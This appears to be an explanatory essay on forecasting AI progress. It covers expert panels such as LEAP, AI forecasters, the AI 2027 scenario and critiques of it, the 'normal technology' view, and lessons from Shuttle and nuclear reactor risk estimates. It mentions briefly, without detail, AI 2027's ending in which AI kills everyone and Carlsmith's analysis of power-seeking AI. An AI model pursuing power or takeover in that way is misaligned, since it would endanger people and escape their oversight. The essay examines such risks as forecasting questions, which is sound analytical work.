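The superforecasters changed their answers the most, about halving the gap between them and the experts. Their most common top choice was a technology of the decade in 2025 and a technology of the century by 2026. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

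A calibrated forecaster can't expect their own forecasts to keep rising, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now. One increase over nine months may be a sensible response to surprising news. If the averages keep rising in survey after survey, the panel is probably reacting too slowly.

Some of LEAP's forecasts have already proved too low. In mid-2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030 on the first three tiers of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored above 90% on the harder fourth tier. The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons for the end of 2026 were also too low.

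The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a forecast that proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, there were only 15 hard problems at the time, and each of the best earlier models had solved just one. GPT-5.2 solved five, so four more correct answers were enough to reach the score predicted for the end of 2030.

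The panel's full record may turn out better than these examples suggest. Progress can exceed a 2030 forecast well before 2030, but no one can know that the forecast was too high until that year arrives, so the first long-range forecasts to fail will always be those that underestimated progress. Questions with a fixed near date will be a fairer test, including those about adoption and investment, where forecasters have less often been too low.

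### AI systems as forecasters

One LEAP question concerned ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark comparing how accurately AI systems and people forecast real events. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the best human score by 2028. Good Judgment, the company that works with superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary had wrongly made the forecasters sound bullish.

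*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Metaculus has found much the same. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily explain. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The superforecasters may still be right about 2028, because neither result shows AI beating skilled humans.

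AI forecasters could ease the shortage of data on who forecasts well, but forecasting contests mostly use ordinary questions that resolve soon. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how forecasting skill declines on other kinds of question, such as what would follow if some event happened. Questions about unprecedented AI developments are often of that kind.

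### Questions that a panel will settle

Some questions have no agreed measurement to settle them. If someone forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2030, people may still disagree in 2030 about whether it does. The XPT dealt with this by having forecasters estimate the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. LEAP settles some of its questions using the later opinion of its own panel.

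This gives every question an answer, so the institute can score forecasts and pay for accuracy. A panel is also less likely than one philosopher to have an eccentric view. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes a related method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgments. Researchers can then reward them even on questions that will not resolve for a century.

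Both methods reward people for predicting others' opinions, which may be wrong. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who has good reason to think everyone else underestimates a risk scores best by reporting the others' low estimate instead of their own. In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but accuracy on resolved questions was not linked to lower estimates. Judging forecasters by their agreement with others could therefore lead to a more reassuring conclusion about AI than the outcomes so far justify.

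LEAP's forecast about AGI needs careful reading because the panel settles the question. In spring 2026, panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

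The 2050 date therefore applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees this century. The chance of agreement by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% later, around 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. Combining medians like this is only approximate, but the headline date is clearly earlier than the experts' full forecast implies.

### An error in reporting a panel-settled question

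A question in LEAP's first survey caused a more serious problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's paper reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the share of panellists.

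The commenter Yarrow Bouchard noticed that the LEAP survey paper had treated a share of votes as a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, then separated three questions that the paper had mixed up.

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

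Only the last is what the institute asked. titotal gives the example of someone who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens, and that the panel has a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it doesn't. This person's answer to the second question is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

The same arithmetic applies to the third question if 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other. The expected share is again 36%, which is the best answer if the forecaster's score depends on the squared error, as in LEAP. If the score depended on the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. The same belief about AI can lead to an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

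The published figure is consistent with very different beliefs about rapid progress. If an expert with those views about the panel answered 23%, the expert's own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. If the expert instead expected 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was true and nobody to choose it otherwise, the same answer would imply a probability of about 29%.

Respondents were probably confused too. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because so many people misunderstood it. If some panellists gave probabilities and others gave shares, nobody can now tell which answers are which.

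The institute corrected the wording, so the paper now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design on the grounds that they can score forecasts of the panel's later choice, and that the panel as a whole may be more reliable than any one member. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call any outcome rapid but can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. titotal replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel, and proposed asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, followed by scoreable questions about the panel. This would make the survey longer, but it would reveal what experts believe. Karger also pointed out that the paper's main findings don't depend on this question, which is fair, although it was among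 the few that asked about AI progress in general.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032, though their question uses a somewhat different standard. Someone who expects less progress still has to choose "slow", and may come to see it as the minimum. One of the paper's authors, not speaking for the institute, answered that panellists choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covers worlds with less progress. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

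Experts in LEAP now also forecast other outcomes under slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on a survey in June and July 2026, reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. In advanced economies, the median expert expects economic growth to reach 5% a year by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with about 2% in the past two decades. Researchers will have to decide which scenario occurred before they can score the forecasts, and they will be able to score only the forecasts for that scenario.

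## Reasoning from a causal story

The LEAP panel's experts gave numbers for 2050 under slow and rapid AI progress, but the numbers don't show how the world would get there. Narrative reasoning supplies the missing chain of causes. It needs no past cases, so people rely on it most for events that have none.

Readers often confuse forecasts, scenarios and step-by-step causal models. A forecast gives the chance of a stated event, and others can score it afterwards. A scenario describes one possible course of events, even an unlikely one, so that planners can ask how they would cope. A step-by-step causal model breaks the path to an event into stages, estimates the chance of each stage given the earlier ones, and multiplies these chances together, as Carlsmith did for the risk from power-seeking AI.

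Scenario planning began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, presented managers with scenarios in which oil-producing countries sharply raised prices. When those countries did so in 1973, Shell adapted faster than most of its rivals. Wack attached no probabilities to his scenarios, because he wanted managers to rethink how the oil market worked. Shell's success is therefore evidence that scenarios help people prepare, but it provides little evidence about whether they help people forecast.

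### How detail misleads

A chain of events can never be more probable than any single event in it. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often think it can be, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination at university. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

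Professional forecasters can mistakenly rate a causal story as more likely than one of the events in it. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, although the second event is only one way for the first to happen. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break in relations easier to imagine.

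Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps guards against overestimating the chance that the whole story happens. If a story has five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

However, several routes may lead to the same outcome. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. If all three share a first step with an 80% chance, but are otherwise independent and still have a 33% chance each overall, the figure falls to 64%. A low probability for one detailed story about AI is therefore a weak reason to dismiss its outcome.

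Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look far too unlikely. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee and gave him even odds at each, which comes to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived the first stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his odds at later stages should rise. Even odds at the first two stages and 80% at the other four would have given about 10%.

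### Experts with one big idea

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analyzed more than 80,000 probability estimates about politics and economics that 284 experts had made over about two decades. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called experts who explained the world through one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many smaller ones foxes. The foxes forecast better. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own fields, where they knew enough to build a persuasive case for what their theory implied. Even the foxes did worse than formal statistical models.

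Tetlock also asked experts to work through scenarios in detail, and this sometimes made their forecasts worse. As they imagined more ways for each outcome to happen, they raised its probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs, because they found more of the stories plausible.

In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed linking scenarios to clusters of questions that forecasters can score within a few years. Suppose a forecaster considers a fast and a slow story of AI progress equally likely. She thinks an AI system has a 60% chance of writing a research paper that passes expert review within a year if the fast story is right, and a 15% chance if the slow one is. If it happens, her probability for the fast story rises to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. If it doesn't,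 the probability falls to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.85), or 32%. If she had given the event the same chance under both stories, the outcome would not have changed her probability for either.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". The essay gives his best guess for 2022, then his best guess for 2023 given that, and so on. Collier (2026) went through how those guesses turned out with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

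| Kokotajlo's story in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, training a leading model costs over $100 million and revenue covers it | Both happened |
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | The US imposed them in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | New factories opened late and the shortage got worse |
| In 2025, AI agents can use computers by themselves, after training on games such as *Diplomacy* | Agents arrived, but developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research |
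| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Over a billion do |
| AI propaganda helps to split the internet into separate political camps by 2026 | Little sign of it |

He also foresaw that developers would get better answers by letting models write notes to themselves first, which is now called chain of thought. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be with existing technology, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

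*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) divides the essay's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions. The grader judged 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions fully correct for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The scores are rough because the grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for the individual claims, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The result is still impressive for an essay that covered technology, business and politics, though the political predictions did much worse than the technical ones.

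Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to come true than a few separate claims. He writes stories anyway, because spelling out the steps can show that an idea is more plausible than it seemed, or that its parts don't fit together. It can also raise new questions. When his story reached the point where people would ask chatbots about their feelings, he first wondered how chatbots would learn to talk about them.

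### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland explains that he and his coauthors chose what they thought most likely for the main points, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals.

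*AI 2027* is named for the year its team thought most likely, which is different from their median. Someone who gives 20% to 2027 and 10% to each of the next eight years thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but also that there is an 80% chance the event will come later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers missed this distinction and reported a confident prediction for 2027.

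Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened after ten months. They judged most of its descriptions accurate, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to find many users. From the measurable predictions, they estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
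|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults), mid-2025, from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over its nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors use the pace to correct the scenario's dates. In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding about 21 months after April 2025 and reaches superintelligence after about 33. At 65% of that speed, the two milestones would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the pace to about 75%, which would move the dates to August 2027 and the end of 2028. The method assumes that the order of events is right and only the speed is wrong.

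The authors graded their own work but didn't choose the most flattering method. Averaging all 15 measurable predictions, seven of which concerned computing power, gives 75%. They preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%.

Second Thoughts, a website that covers AI, raised the stronger objection that most of the 65% came from indirect measures, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. It said that AI's speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario's other events, had reached only 17% of the forecast. Someone from the AI 2027 side answered that AI companies' revenue, another measure of real usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

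The AI 2027 team's record for 2025 is good evidence that they understand the industry, but only weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because many of their early successes also fit a much slower story of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who tell such a story, would also have expected unreliable agents in 2025. In a joint essay that November, the two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general systems arrived.

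### The model behind the date

Besides the story, the authors published a quantitative model of when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. The physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined its code. In one version, the authors gave about 40% weight to a curve in which the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, doubles faster and faster. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. An endless series of such doublings takes

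4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date was still mid-2026.

titotal drew another curve that fits the past data equally well. It gives a time horizon of a few months in 2030, where a fitted version of the authors' curve gives infinity. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible justification, whose dates for superhuman coders ranged from under a year away to never. He also found that one calculation the authors described, based on the benchmark RE-Bench, never entered the simulation, and that a widely shared graph of their forecast did not come from the model.

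Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward and agreed to correct several mistakes, including the graph. They defended relying on judgement where data are missing, and called their forecast the best available of its kind. In Lifland's revised model, the median arrival date for superhuman coders moved to about 2029 or 2030, but the chance of their arriving by the end of 2027 was still 25% to 40%.

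Other readers took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* values the corrections but says titotal sometimes demands too close a fit with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but argues that a flawed model can still help people decide what to do.

titotal seems right about how to read the model. Its dates depended mostly on choices that the data could not settle, so it was the authors' judgement in mathematical form, and its agreement with their story added little support. That does not make their judgement worthless. It does mean that readers should weigh it as the opinion of a few well-informed people.

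### How the authors changed their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication of AI 2027) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
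| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later during 2025, partly because they had corrected their model and partly because a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. In 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster growth in time horizons. They lowered their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

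METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and this led to a larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect that during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI will match top experts across the board before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

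Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. titotal had warned that their uncertainty ranges were much too narrow, and on this measure he was right, although progress was faster than they had forecast. The speed-up itself is uncertain because METR's estimate has a wide range.

### AI as a normal technology

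Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month as AI 2027, tells a slower story. By "normal" they mean that AI will not act like a new species, though its effects could still be large. They argue that inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to reorganise their work each have their own speed limit. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners put them where the steam engine had stood. Productivity rose strongly only decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and routines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

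In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tell readers who were persuaded because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may have misunderstood the argument. It is about how quickly society absorbs AI, so the strength or weakness of a model is not much evidence for or against it. This makes the causal story more robust than a prediction of benchmark scores, but also harder to test.

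The original essay does contain some predictions that people can check.

- **Forecasting.** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at predicting events such as elections. By the summer of 2026 AI systems had roughly drawn level with professional forecasters, so this prediction still stands but could soon fail.
- **Persuasion.** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This is harder to settle, because researchers can't ethically run the most direct test.
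- **Work.** More and more jobs will consist of directing and checking AI systems. AI 2027's authors would expect the same for a while, so early evidence of it would not favour either side.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. AI coding tools have spread much faster than electric motors did. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year about nine months after its release. But programmers can test software easily and undo mistakes, so under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, programming should have the fastest adoption. Slow change in hospitals and courts would support their argument, while fast change would be strong evidence against it.

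theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will learn to do everything people can do. He sees no reason why it wouldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train a model on the recordings. If he is right, AI could eventually manage the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow, and new companies without human staff could bypass old ones. Licensing rules, clinical trials and customers' trust would still take time.

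Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) on 10 November 2026, the day Lifland and colleagues announced their new dates. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials go on taking years. They treat such delays as the starting point for analysis and ask how regulators could safely speed up testing.

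Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They see a growing gap between how AI performs on such work and how it performs on tasks whose results a computer can check. They intend to repeat the trials with newer models. If reviewers began to accept such papers regularly, the fast story would become much more plausible. If reviewers kept rejecting them while companies reported ever larger speed-ups, that would suggest the companies were measuring the wrong thing.

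### Stories that failed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would be better than radiologists at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become good at finding many conditions in scans, but American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His causal story had an unstated second step, that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once machines could read scans. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to take and bear legal responsibility, and demand for scans keeps growing.

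Forecasters reasoning from sensible mechanisms have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but three years later deep-learning systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

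People tend to forget such failures and remember the hits, which makes storytelling look more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each write a story containing five claims, each with an even chance of coming true. About 31 of them will get all five right by luck. If readers share only those 31 stories, their authors will seem to be skilled forecasters.

This matters for "What 2026 Looks Like", because many people know the essay only because it turned out well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that someone who missed its date could take it for a slightly garbled history, but he co-wrote AI 2027 and is not a neutral judge. Luck is a less likely explanation because the essay made dozens of claims, and few people wrote detailed year-by-year stories about AI in 2021, so there were few that could have succeeded by accident. When Collier asked how much the essay's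 success should raise her trust in AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered that it should count for something but was far from decisive, since the newer scenario involves more technological change.

A fairer test is to grade all of a story's predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. One prediction, that AI models anyone can download would fall far behind, was clearly wrong.

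The annual State of AI Report grades its own forecasts for the year ahead. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, a success rate of 48%. This record includes the misses, but it can't show how much skill went into the forecasts, because they had no probabilities attached and safer predictions would have scored higher.

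## Other fields with few past events

Forecasters have made scored predictions about AI for only about ten years, and many of the most important questions are unresolved. Engineers, energy analysts and volcanologists have applied the same methods to rare or unprecedented events for much longer, so people can compare more of their estimates with what happened.

### The Space Shuttle

The *Challenger* accident of January 1986, on the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, killed all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

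The managers could have started from a large reference class. A NASA range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 4%. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable rate for a mature rocket, because the count included failures from early design errors. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two such rockets as boosters, which doubles the chance of a booster failure.

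NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success for a vehicle with people on board is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

The Shuttle made its last flight in 2011. NASA had lost two in 135 flights, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or 1 in 68.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of a loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
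|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Jeffreys prior after 24 safe flights | 1 in 50 | 2.7 |
| Laplace's rule after 24 safe flights | 1 in 26 | 5.2 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

Laplace's rule uses no information about rockets, and its estimate was 2.6 times too high, while the managers' estimate was about 1,500 times too low. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million.

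The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* were weak evidence about whether NASA's engineers or its managers had estimated the risk correctly. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the flights favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.3. The loss of *Challenger* then favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000. Someone who had originally thought the managers' figure 100 times more likely to be right would now think the engineers' figure about eight times more likely.

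The engineers had evidence of danger before any shuttle was lost, because earlier flights had gone wrong in smaller ways. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, though the seals were not designed to erode. Officials said the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a new bridge is meant to carry a load without damage, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor at all. The engineers did not understand why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so they could not rule out much deeper erosion on the next one.

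Estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail varied with the estimator's job.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of that record was 64% if the Marshall engineers' estimate of the risk was right, but only 7% to 26% if the consultant's was. The consultant had the least reason to please NASA but was probably too pessimistic, so an independent estimate isn't necessarily accurate.

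Feynman studied the boosters, the engines and the onboard computers, and noted that nobody had done the same for the orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew) or the external fuel tank. In 2003 a piece of foam from *Columbia*'s tank broke a hole in the orbiter's wing, and the craft disintegrated on its return. Foam had struck orbiters on earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Feynman had described managers treating cracked turbine blades the same way.

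Like NASA, AI developers assess the safety of their own products and have to decide whether an incident that did no harm is reassuring or a warning. In other ways the Shuttle was a much easier case, because the same design flew 135 times, thousands of other rockets had flown before it, and nobody could dispute whether a loss had occurred. A new AI model can differ greatly from the last one, so a run of releases without a disaster is even weaker evidence of safety than 24 safe Shuttle flights.

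### Nuclear reactors

In the early years of nuclear power, there were too few reactors to estimate the risk of an accident from past cases. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts instead, and put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Opponents of nuclear power often quoted the report containing this estimate because it also described how bad such an accident could be. An update in the 1960s found even worse consequences because reactors had become larger.

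The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Engineers lacked the data and methods to show this until the late 1960s, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work. By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees, which let analysts calculate the chance of an accident that had never happened from the failure rates of parts that often fail.

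A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. Suppose a reactor loses its emergency cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a flood or a badly written maintenance manual. The chance that both fail is then

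0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108,

or about 1 in 900. The shared cause makes the accident 11 times as likely, although each pump is exactly as reliable as before.

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary includes a question about the year 2000 with 1,000 reactors operating. At the estimated rate, 1,000 reactors would have a core melt about every 20 years.

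Reactors around the world have since run for roughly 19,000 years in total. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect about one core melt. Five cores have melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per 6,300 reactor-years, or one melted core per 3,800. The rate would be higher still if it included lesser damage, such as the melting of some fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980.

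The estimate therefore looks three to five times too low, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Even if 1 in 20,000 were right, there would be about a 7% chance of three or more accidents. The study also covered only American designs, and Chernobyl's reactor was very different. American reactors have had one core melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years, which would happen about one time in five if the estimate were right.

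Even counting the core melts took years. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article that compared the reactor safety study of that name with operating experience, concluded that the study's figure for core melts could not be an underestimate. Nobody had yet seen inside the Three Mile Island reactor, which had been damaged in 1979. Engineers first lowered a camera into it in 1982, and only later found that about half of the core had melted.

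Fault trees contain only the failures that their makers think of. According to the NRC's history, they were good at revealing unexpected weaknesses, but the odds they gave were realistic only with enough data and imagination. The NRC's 1990 reassessment of five American reactors lists several problems that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking seals on the coolant pumps, systems that depend on one another, and single causes that disable several safety systems at once. Analysts had also missed some ways to stop an accident once it had begun, which made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The NRC advised caution about any estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because rare events that nobody had considered could easily matter more than those in the model.

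Human error was another weak point. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved the core. At Chernobyl the operators had disabled safety systems to carry out a test. The 1975 study had also treated each reactor separately, but at Fukushima one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors, and three melted down.

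The study was still useful because it showed that small leaks and human error were a greater danger than the huge pipe breaks regulators had been concentrating on. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak, and according to the NRC's history, the study had been heading for irrelevance until then. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis had judged that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated", though not that its central estimate was necessarily wrong.

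Murray and colleagues' risk models of AI-enabled cyberattacks and Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI resemble fault trees because they also combine the probabilities of several steps. They have the same two weaknesses, since steps can share a cause and the analysis can miss routes to the outcome. Reactor analysts had failure rates for pumps and valves measured over thousands of uses, but AI analysts have to ask experts for most of the equivalent figures.

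### Energy technology costs

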